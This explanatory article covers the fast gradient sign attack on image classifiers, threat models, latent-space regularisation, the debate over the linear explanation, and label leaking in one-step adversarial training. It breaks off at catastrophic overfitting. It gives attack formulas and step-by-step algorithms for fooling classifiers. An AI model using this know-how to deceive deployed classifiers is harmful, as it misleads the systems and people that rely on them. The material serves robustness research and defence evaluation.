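# The fast gradient sign attack on image classifiers, and whether regularising the latent space resists it

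## Image classifiers, white-box attackers and latent spaces

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. These networks do well on ordinary photographs but badly on deliberately altered ones. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a picture of a pig that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a carefully chosen pattern of noise, scaled by 0.005, makes the network label the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person still sees the same pig.

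A picture altered to fool a classifier is called an adversarial example. The idea predates deep learning. Researchers were fooling linear spam filters with altered messages in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples by following a model's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack of this kind. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error to first order.

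Some proposed defences regularise the latent space, which consists of the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the label. Regularising it means training the network to favour some arrangements of these numbers over others. A network trained this way may resist FGSM but still be fooled by a stronger attack, so any judgement of these defences depends on who the attacker is and what they are allowed to do.

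### From pixels to a label

Write x for a picture, laid out as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and y for its true class. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns x into another list of numbers, the features h(x). A final linear layer turns the features into one score per class:

z(x) = W h(x) + b

These scores are the logits, and the network's label is the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

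p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. The network labels the image correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, rather than acting on the margin directly. This loss is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability p_y near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. The loss and the margin are closely related because p_y depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin.

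As a small example, suppose a network classifies pictures of four grey pixels, two on top and two below, as "brighter on top" or "brighter below". The first feature is the sum of the top pixels minus the sum of the bottom pixels, or zero if the difference is negative. The second feature is the bottom sum minus the top sum, again with negative values set to zero. Each logit is five times its feature. A picture with both top pixels at 0.6 and both bottom pixels at 0.5 has features (0.2, 0) and logits (1, 0). The margin is 1, the probability of the correct class is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

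Training and attacking both use gradients of this loss. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to make the loss small, while an attack holds the weights fixed and searches for a change δ to the picture that makes the loss large (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Lecture 11*). In the small network, the gradient for the weight that joins the first feature to the first class is about −0.05, so training would raise that weight a little. The gradient is about −1.3 for each top pixel and +1.3 for each bottom one, so an attacker would darken the top and brighten the bottom.

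For a network of any size, the chain rule splits the pixel gradient into factors:

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − e_y)

Here J(x) is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel (the Jacobian), and e_y is a list with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. A small gradient can come from features that hardly react to the pixels, which would be a real improvement, or from a network so confident that p is almost equal to e_y. In the second case, an image that fools the network may be as close to the original as before.

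### What the attacker may do

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They consider it part of the defence because, they argue, a robustness claim with no stated attacker is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, so resisting them is stronger evidence of robustness, and robustness figures for image classifiers normally refer to them.

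The attacker's capabilities need a limit, since an attacker free to change everything could replace a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner. The usual limit is a budget ε in the L∞ norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, allows eight steps up or down. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others, as long as the results stay between 0 and 255.

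In the four-pixel network, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the first feature from 0.2 to about 0.07, because the small changes to the four pixels all reduce it. The margin drops from 1 to 0.37 and the label stays the same, but a budget of 13/255 is enough to flip it. No other network could do much better on this picture, because a change of 0.05 per pixel lets the attacker make all four pixels equal, and an evenly grey picture has no right answer. Real budgets are meant to stay well below that point, so that the true class remains obvious to a person.

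Mądry and colleagues mention other possible limits, such as allowing only small rotations, or only perturbations that leave a chosen network's hidden features roughly unchanged. Real attackers may not respect any of these limits. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. This modest defence is persuasive on the whole, though passing the test still proves little about how a model will perform in deployment.

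### An attacker who knows everything

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the current reference for terms describing what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, the weights and any defence, and so can compute the pixel gradient exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights.

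An attacker can still craft adversarial examples without access to a network's internals. If the network returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack may need no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses full white-box access to build adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target. These examples often fool the target too, apparently because different networks trained on the same task learn similar boundaries.

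Vassilev and colleagues grant that black-box attacks are the most practical kind and that the white-box assumptions are very strong. Researchers still test defences against an attacker who knows everything, partly because designs leak. Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, therefore holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Carlini and colleagues do allow a defender some secrets, comparable to an encryption key, provided that they are easy to replace and that nobody can extract them through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet these conditions, but the defence algorithm itself does not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an influential attack paper from 2018, is a little more lenient about the weights, but it still requires any convincing threat model to reveal the architecture and the training algorithm and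 to allow queries.

Testing a system against an adversary is also useful when no one is expected to attack it. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary searching for it may find it at once. If a powerful adversary can't make the system fail, that is good evidence that random chance won't either.

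A classifier that resists every attack a fully informed adversary could mount also resists every black-box attack under the same budget, but the reverse does not hold. Resisting FGSM alone does not establish white-box robustness, because FGSM is only one such attack. It is quick, and using the true gradient makes it white-box but not necessarily strong. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence under test, and regard an evaluation without them as of very limited use.

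*SoK* (2024), a study of how image-classification papers describe the attacker's knowledge, found that attack and defence papers have long neglected the subject, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Latent space and its regularisation

In the four-pixel network, the latent space is a plane, and each picture is a point whose coordinates are its two features. The example above is at (0.2, 0). Pictures that are brighter on top lie along the horizontal axis and those brighter below lie along the vertical axis, so the last layer separates them along the diagonal between the axes. Real networks have many hidden layers, each with its own latent space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

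An attacker who controls only the pixels cannot move an image's point in latent space wherever they like. The attack's success depends on how far a pixel change within the budget can move the point, compared with the point's distance from the decision boundary. Regularising the latent space aims to train the classifier so that points lie farther from the boundary or move less when the pixels change.

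Regularisation in general means adding something to training that discourages certain solutions, usually because they fit the training data too closely. The best-known example is a penalty on large weights. Latent-space regularisation applies the idea to the activations. Either the training loss gains a term that depends on the features,

L(x, y) + λ R(h(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty R, or the training procedure alters the hidden activations directly, for instance by adding noise to them.

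A penalty of this sort can easily achieve nothing. Let R be the sum of the squared features, which is 0.04 for the example picture. Training can halve the weights that produce the features and double those in the last layer. This lowers the penalty to 0.01 and crowds the points in the latent plane together, but it leaves every logit, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. A regulariser has to change the ratio between reach and gap, and tidy clusters in a plot of the latent space are not evidence that it has.

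Researchers have tried five main ways of regularising the latent space. The first compresses the latent code, so that it keeps only limited information about the picture, or trains it alongside an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. The second pulls the features of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The third penalises how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input, which amounts to shrinking the Jacobian J. The fourth smooths the network's behaviour by training on mixtures of the hidden states of two pictures, or by encouraging similar logits for paired pictures. The fifth adds a latent penalty to adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures freshly attacked at each step.

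Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, certified methods such as randomised smoothing, and formal verification the most promising directions for defence against such attacks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no allowed change alters the label.

### Three datasets and two accuracies

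Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The standard version of ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and an image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.

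The usual L∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and often 4/255 for ImageNet. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a network can remove most changes of 0.3 by in effect rounding each pixel to black or white. This doesn't work for photographs, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence for a defence.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Pictures that it already got wrong count as failures. On ten balanced classes, random guessing scores about 10%, but robust accuracy can fall to zero because the attacker knows the correct label and alters each picture to make the classifier choose a different one.

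The aim is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of pictures for which *no* change within the budget produces a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues point out that this is usually intractable to compute exactly. Average performance can be estimated from the mean over a sample of pictures, but worst-case performance requires a search around each picture. An attack is such a search and may miss changes that cause errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Suppose a network correctly labels 6,000 of 10,000 test pictures under FGSM and 500 under a stronger search, such as the many-step attack PGD or the standard set of attacks AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 5%, although it scored 60% under FGSM.

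## How the fast gradient sign method works and what it first showed

Finding the most damaging change within a budget is hard because a deep network's loss is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. FGSM replaces that function, near the picture, with a straight-line approximation whose worst case has a simple formula. It needs only one gradient per picture, whereas an earlier attack had to solve a slow optimisation problem for each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and also offered it as evidence for a theory of why adversarial examples exist. The attack is still used, but the theory has held up less well.

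### The worst step under a linear approximation

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at the original picture, and d for the number of pixel values. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Changing one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ. The best change under the approximation is therefore

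x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where the sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short.

Because the attack limits the change in the L∞ norm, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. If the attack instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm), the best step would follow the gradient itself and change the sensitive pixels most. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show that, in general, the loss rises to first order by ε times the gradient's size in the dual norm, which is the L1 norm for an L∞ attack and the L2 norm for an L2 attack.

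In the four-pixel network, a budget of 8/255 lowers both top pixels from 0.6 to about 0.569 and raises both bottom pixels from 0.5 to about 0.531. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 0.31 to 0.48, but it rises to 0.52 because the loss curves upwards as the margin shrinks. The approximation still gives the right direction, since no other change within the budget would raise the loss more.

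### The algorithm and its variants

The whole attack takes six steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the true class.
2. Hold the weights fixed and backpropagate to the pixels, which gives ∇ₓL.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the picture.
5. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Classify the new picture. The attack has succeeded if the label is wrong.

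Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write the clipping as a single formula, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

Clipping enforces both the budget and the range of valid pixel values. FGSM takes a single step that can't exceed the budget, so only the range matters. A pixel at 0.99 that should rise to 1.02 stops at 1, which is the most harmful valid value under the linear approximation. The attack can still fail, because the real loss may not follow that approximation.

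A targeted version aims at a chosen class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for class t. Kurakin and colleagues proposed choosing the class that the network considers least likely for the original picture. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so mistaking the picture for it is a more serious error. In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tried a random target class, a step along the normalised gradient, and a step that makes the network less certain of its prediction. Another version uses the network's own predicted label in place of the true one, which prevents label leaking, a problem that arises when networks train on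 single-step attacks.

The most important extension is to repeat the step. The basic iterative method changes each pixel by 1/255, clips the image so that no pixel differs from the original by more than the budget, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues used ten steps for a budget of 8/255. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that this method is equivalent to the L∞ form of PGD. The least-likely-class attack can also be repeated this way.

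Repeating the gradient step can make the attack much stronger. Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates between about 63% and 69% under FGSM on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network of the time, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Repeated steps towards the least likely class caused errors more than 99% of the time. On a sample of 1,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255, one copy of the network misclassified 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and, after rounding, 100% under the iterated least-likely-class attack.

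### Where the method is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM involves no approximation at all. This classifier has two classes, which we can label y = +1 and y = −1, and a single score w·x + b whose sign decides the label. Its margin is y(w·x + b), and its loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight when y = +1, and with it when y = −1. The margin becomes

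y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No allowed change can reduce the margin further. The loss depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls, so this is also the largest possible loss, whatever the size of ε (leaving clipping aside). When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, it made errors on 1.6% of the clean pictures and on 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

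Adversarial training of this model therefore has a closed form. It minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

The version printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies the penalty by y, which gives the penalty the right sign only for the positive class.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, a regulariser that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here it sits inside the loss and reduces the margin. Once an image's margin is large, the loss is nearly flat and the term has almost no effect, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference mattered in practice when they trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST. The network trained well with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25. With L1 weight decay on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left it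 with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the link to deep networks. To first order, training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM pictures is equivalent to adding (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁ to the training loss. FGSM training therefore penalises the network's sensitivity to its input, at least while ε is small enough for the approximation to hold.

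### How small changes add up

A linear score on CIFAR-10 pictures shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Suppose each of the 3,072 weights has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255. FGSM makes every pixel push the score in the same direction, for a total shift of

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now change every pixel by 8/255 again but choose each direction by a coin toss. Most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of

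√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the FGSM perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. FGSM would change the class of a picture with a score of 0.5. Random noise would do so only if it shifted the score by nearly 29 standard deviations from the mean. A classifier's performance on noisy pictures is therefore a very poor guide to its performance under attack.

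### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on several models, including a softmax classifier, which is a single linear layer, and an RBF network, which scores an image by its distance from learned centres.

| Classifier | Dataset and ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
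| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random ±ε noise | MNIST, 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise | MNIST, 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | MNIST, 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

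The budgets are large, although people can still read MNIST digits after a change of 0.25. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is not on the 0 to 1 scale and can't be compared directly with 8/255.

Several of these models were trained to test simple remedies. Training with random noise hardly helped, as we would expect, because the contributions of random noise tend to cancel out. Kurakin and colleagues later got a similar result on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Under FGSM at 8/255, a network trained with random-sign noise was 35.0% accurate, compared with 37.9% for a network trained without it.

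The ensemble tested the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would remove. It misclassified 91.1% of pictures when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one of the twelve members, so the networks evidently shared weaknesses. The generative model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. The hope was that such a model would be confident only about realistic pictures. It mislabelled 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this one failure doesn't rule out every generative approach.

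The RBF network was a partial exception. It mislabelled more than half of the attacked pictures, and its true error at that budget may have been higher, since FGSM was the only attack. But its average confidence was 60.6% on clean pictures and 1.2% on its mistakes, so a system that rejected low-confidence answers could have caught many of those mistakes. Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, though. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack had a high error on its training set.

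Adversarial training gave by far the largest improvement. The training loss was the average of the loss on a clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks built on the original network caused 19.6% error on the trained one, and attacks built on the trained network caused 40.9% error on the original. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network. Perturbing the hidden layers during training gave mixed results.

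By present standards, these early figures are weak evidence of robustness. The adversarially trained network was tested against the same single-step attack it was trained on, so 17.9% is only a lower limit on its true error at that budget. When it was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### The linear explanation

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might occupy extremely improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. They attributed these pockets to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

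Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network built from such parts should respond to many small, coordinated changes much as a linear classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", meaning that the model responds to the faint signal that matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are far stronger.

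Their main evidence was that FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation, succeeded on deep networks. They also moved one MNIST digit steadily along its FGSM direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the label would have kept switching.

The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If any step roughly aligned with the gradient works, two networks with similar weights will share many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues built examples on a maxout network and tested them on the linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for maxout and the much less linear RBF network. Later ImageNet experiments were consistent with this explanation. With a maximum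 perturbation of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of successful FGSM examples from one Inception v3 network also fooled a second copy, compared with only 13% of those from the iterated least-likely-class attack. The single step seems to exploit directions that the networks share, while the iterated attack seems to tailor the perturbation to one network's weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, since each extra pixel adds a small change to the output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at initialisation, it grows only as √d for almost all the standard feedforward architectures of the time. This is because the typical size of a weight shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps the activations at a steady scale. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture and would therefore be about seven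 times as vulnerable.

Work on random networks supports the same idea. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output. The step is roughly 1/√d times as long as the input, where d is the number of input dimensions. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, that would be under 2%. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider class of networks and proves that the relative size of the change tends to zero as d grows. Because random networks are untrained, neither overfitting nor unusual data can explain their vulnerability.

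### Objections

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension because extra pixels increase both the attacker's push and the ordinary score that the push must overcome. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and about 31 on the large ones. That is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

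Both sides calculate correctly but assume different things about the ordinary score. With random weights, the pixels' contributions to that score mostly cancel while the attacker's contributions add up, so the attacker's advantage grows with picture size. With weights that follow the shape of an enlarged digit, the ordinary contributions also add up, and this advantage disappears. Trained networks can fall anywhere between these cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still grew with picture size after training, but that stronger regularisation weakened this growth and eventually removed it, so high dimension makes adversarial examples possible but not inevitable.

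Linearity also does not make adversarial examples inevitable. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of pictures in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which would change a person's answer too.

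Their own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts. Pictures vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If the boundary leans along a direction of little variation, almost every natural picture stays on the correct side, but a small step in that direction crosses it. In one of their calculations, the data has a variance of 1 in one direction and of one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of pictures. Accuracy on a test set would barely change, although the tilted boundary runs very close to the data.

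Tanay and Griffin linked this tilting to overfitting. On the 3s and 7s, they measured the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees under strong regularisation and about 83 degrees under weak regularisation, where much smaller changes fooled the classifier. These changes looked like fine random noise, as they do for deep networks.

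The penalty worked only when the classifier operated on raw pixels. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment after whitening the data, a linear transformation that rescales every direction to have the same variance. At the regularisation strength that gave the best accuracy, the error rate was only 1.5%, but in pixel space the angle was about 90 degrees and a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the label. Rounding error, which whitening magnified, partly explains that extreme figure, but a milder rescaling of each pixel still gave an angle of about 86 degrees. A penalty that looks sensible in a feature space can therefore leave the classifier extremely sensitive to pixels, because the features may magnify directions in which pictures hardly vary. This is a serious concern for latent-space regularisation, although the experiment involved only linear classifiers and fixed transformations.

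*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its slope changes at every border. The paper's algorithm finds all the borders along a line between two pictures. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas both pictures would lie in the same region if the linear explanation were literally true. In one comparison of normally trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as lines in random directions.

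Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that crossing borders might not matter if the slope changed little at each one, so they compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%. This is strong evidence that the linear approximation does not accurately predict how much the output changes, but weaker evidence against FGSM's choice of direction, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. A gradient that triples in length without changing direction has an error of 200%, but its signs stay the same.

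The approximation also becomes less accurate as the budget grows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy with a budget of 2/255. Increasing the budget to 32/255 made little further difference, although the linear approximation would predict a change in loss sixteen times as large. Iterated attacks do better because they recompute the gradient at each step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites their advantage over FGSM as a reason to think that local non-linearity matters.

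### What survives of the explanation

The part of the theory about gradients has held up. Many small pixel changes, each chosen to increase the loss, add up, and their combined effect is often enough to change an undefended network's label in one step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a network's vulnerability was closely related to its average gradient size, and that penalising the gradient gave some protection even against iterated attacks.

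The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has not held up. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces than normally trained ones along the same lines through input space, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This makes sense if steepness makes networks vulnerable, because a network that is both flat and nearly linear around each picture leaves an attacker little to exploit.

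The older view persists in some current work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter pictures so that networks learn little from them, treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network. The drop also depends on steepness, so it is an unreliable measure of linearity.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) report that researchers have not agreed on why ordinary training produces such steep slopes. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its latent space has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed that adversarial training alters superposition, but they did not test whether reducing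 superposition would make a network of that size more robust.

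## What happens when a classifier is trained on single-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network only with FGSM, the attack it had been trained on. Later experiments repeated the training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and also tested the networks with a stronger, multi-step attack. On both datasets, the networks resisted the one-step attack almost perfectly, but the multi-step attack still fooled them on nearly every image.

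One-step training is attractive because FGSM adds only one gradient computation per batch, while a ten-step attack adds ten. Much of the work since 2020 has tried to keep this saving in computation without losing robustness.

### One-step training on ImageNet

In 2016, when adversarial training had only been tried on small problems, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3, using 50 machines and about 150,000 training steps. In each batch of 32 pictures, they replaced 16 with versions attacked against the current network. They then minimised

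(Σ L(clean) + λ Σ L(attacked)) / (16 + 16λ)

with λ = 0.3, which gave the attacked pictures about 23% of the total weight. The budget varied at random from picture to picture, between 0 and 16/255, because networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

The main runs used the one-step least-likely-class attack instead of FGSM. The table gives top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's top prediction, for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

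| Attack at test time | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
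| Basic iterative method | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative method | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% with perturbations of 16/255, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points. Under the iterated version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network was only 1.5% accurate, barely more than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Under the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

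Making the network larger mostly helped against one-step attacks. With twice as many filters in each layer, an adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate under these attacks as on clean pictures. Larger networks usually did better against iterated attacks too, but none came close to its clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks. This took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy and did not make the network robust, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Training on iterated attacks did, however, later become the standard defence.

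### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, the network became more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

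At 8/255, FGSM raised the network's accuracy by 12.1 points, which an attack that works as intended should never do. The network mislabelled at least 12 in every 100 pictures when they were clean but labelled them correctly after the attack, and these made up more than half of its mistakes on clean pictures.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. By their definition, a picture's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies a version attacked using the true label but misclassifies a version attacked without it. The true label y enters the FGSM formula through the loss gradient, which contains the term p − e_y, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on y. Because a single step makes this dependence simple and predictable, a network that sees thousands of such patterns in training can learn to recover the label from them. The effect disappeared with attacks that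 never use the true label and with iterated attacks, presumably because iterated attacks produce more varied patterns.

Label leaking had also occurred in the MNIST network of 2014, but too rarely for anyone to notice. At a budget of 0.3, it affected 79 of the 10,000 test digits, far fewer than the number of errors the attack caused.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label, and recommend the version that uses the predicted label instead. This changes nothing for pictures the network already labels correctly, since the two labels are the same, but for mislabelled pictures it removes the information that could have corrected the mistake.

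The advice removes the false optimism caused by label leaking, but one-step tests can still mislead by a larger amount. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the true label, and the first row of the table shows no sign of leaking. Yet the same kind of network that scored 73.9% under this attack scored 1.5% under its iterated version.

### A collapse within one epoch

Kurakin and colleagues reported results for finished networks, so their results don't show whether a network had been robust earlier in training. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that networks trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 become fairly robust at first, then lose that robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting.

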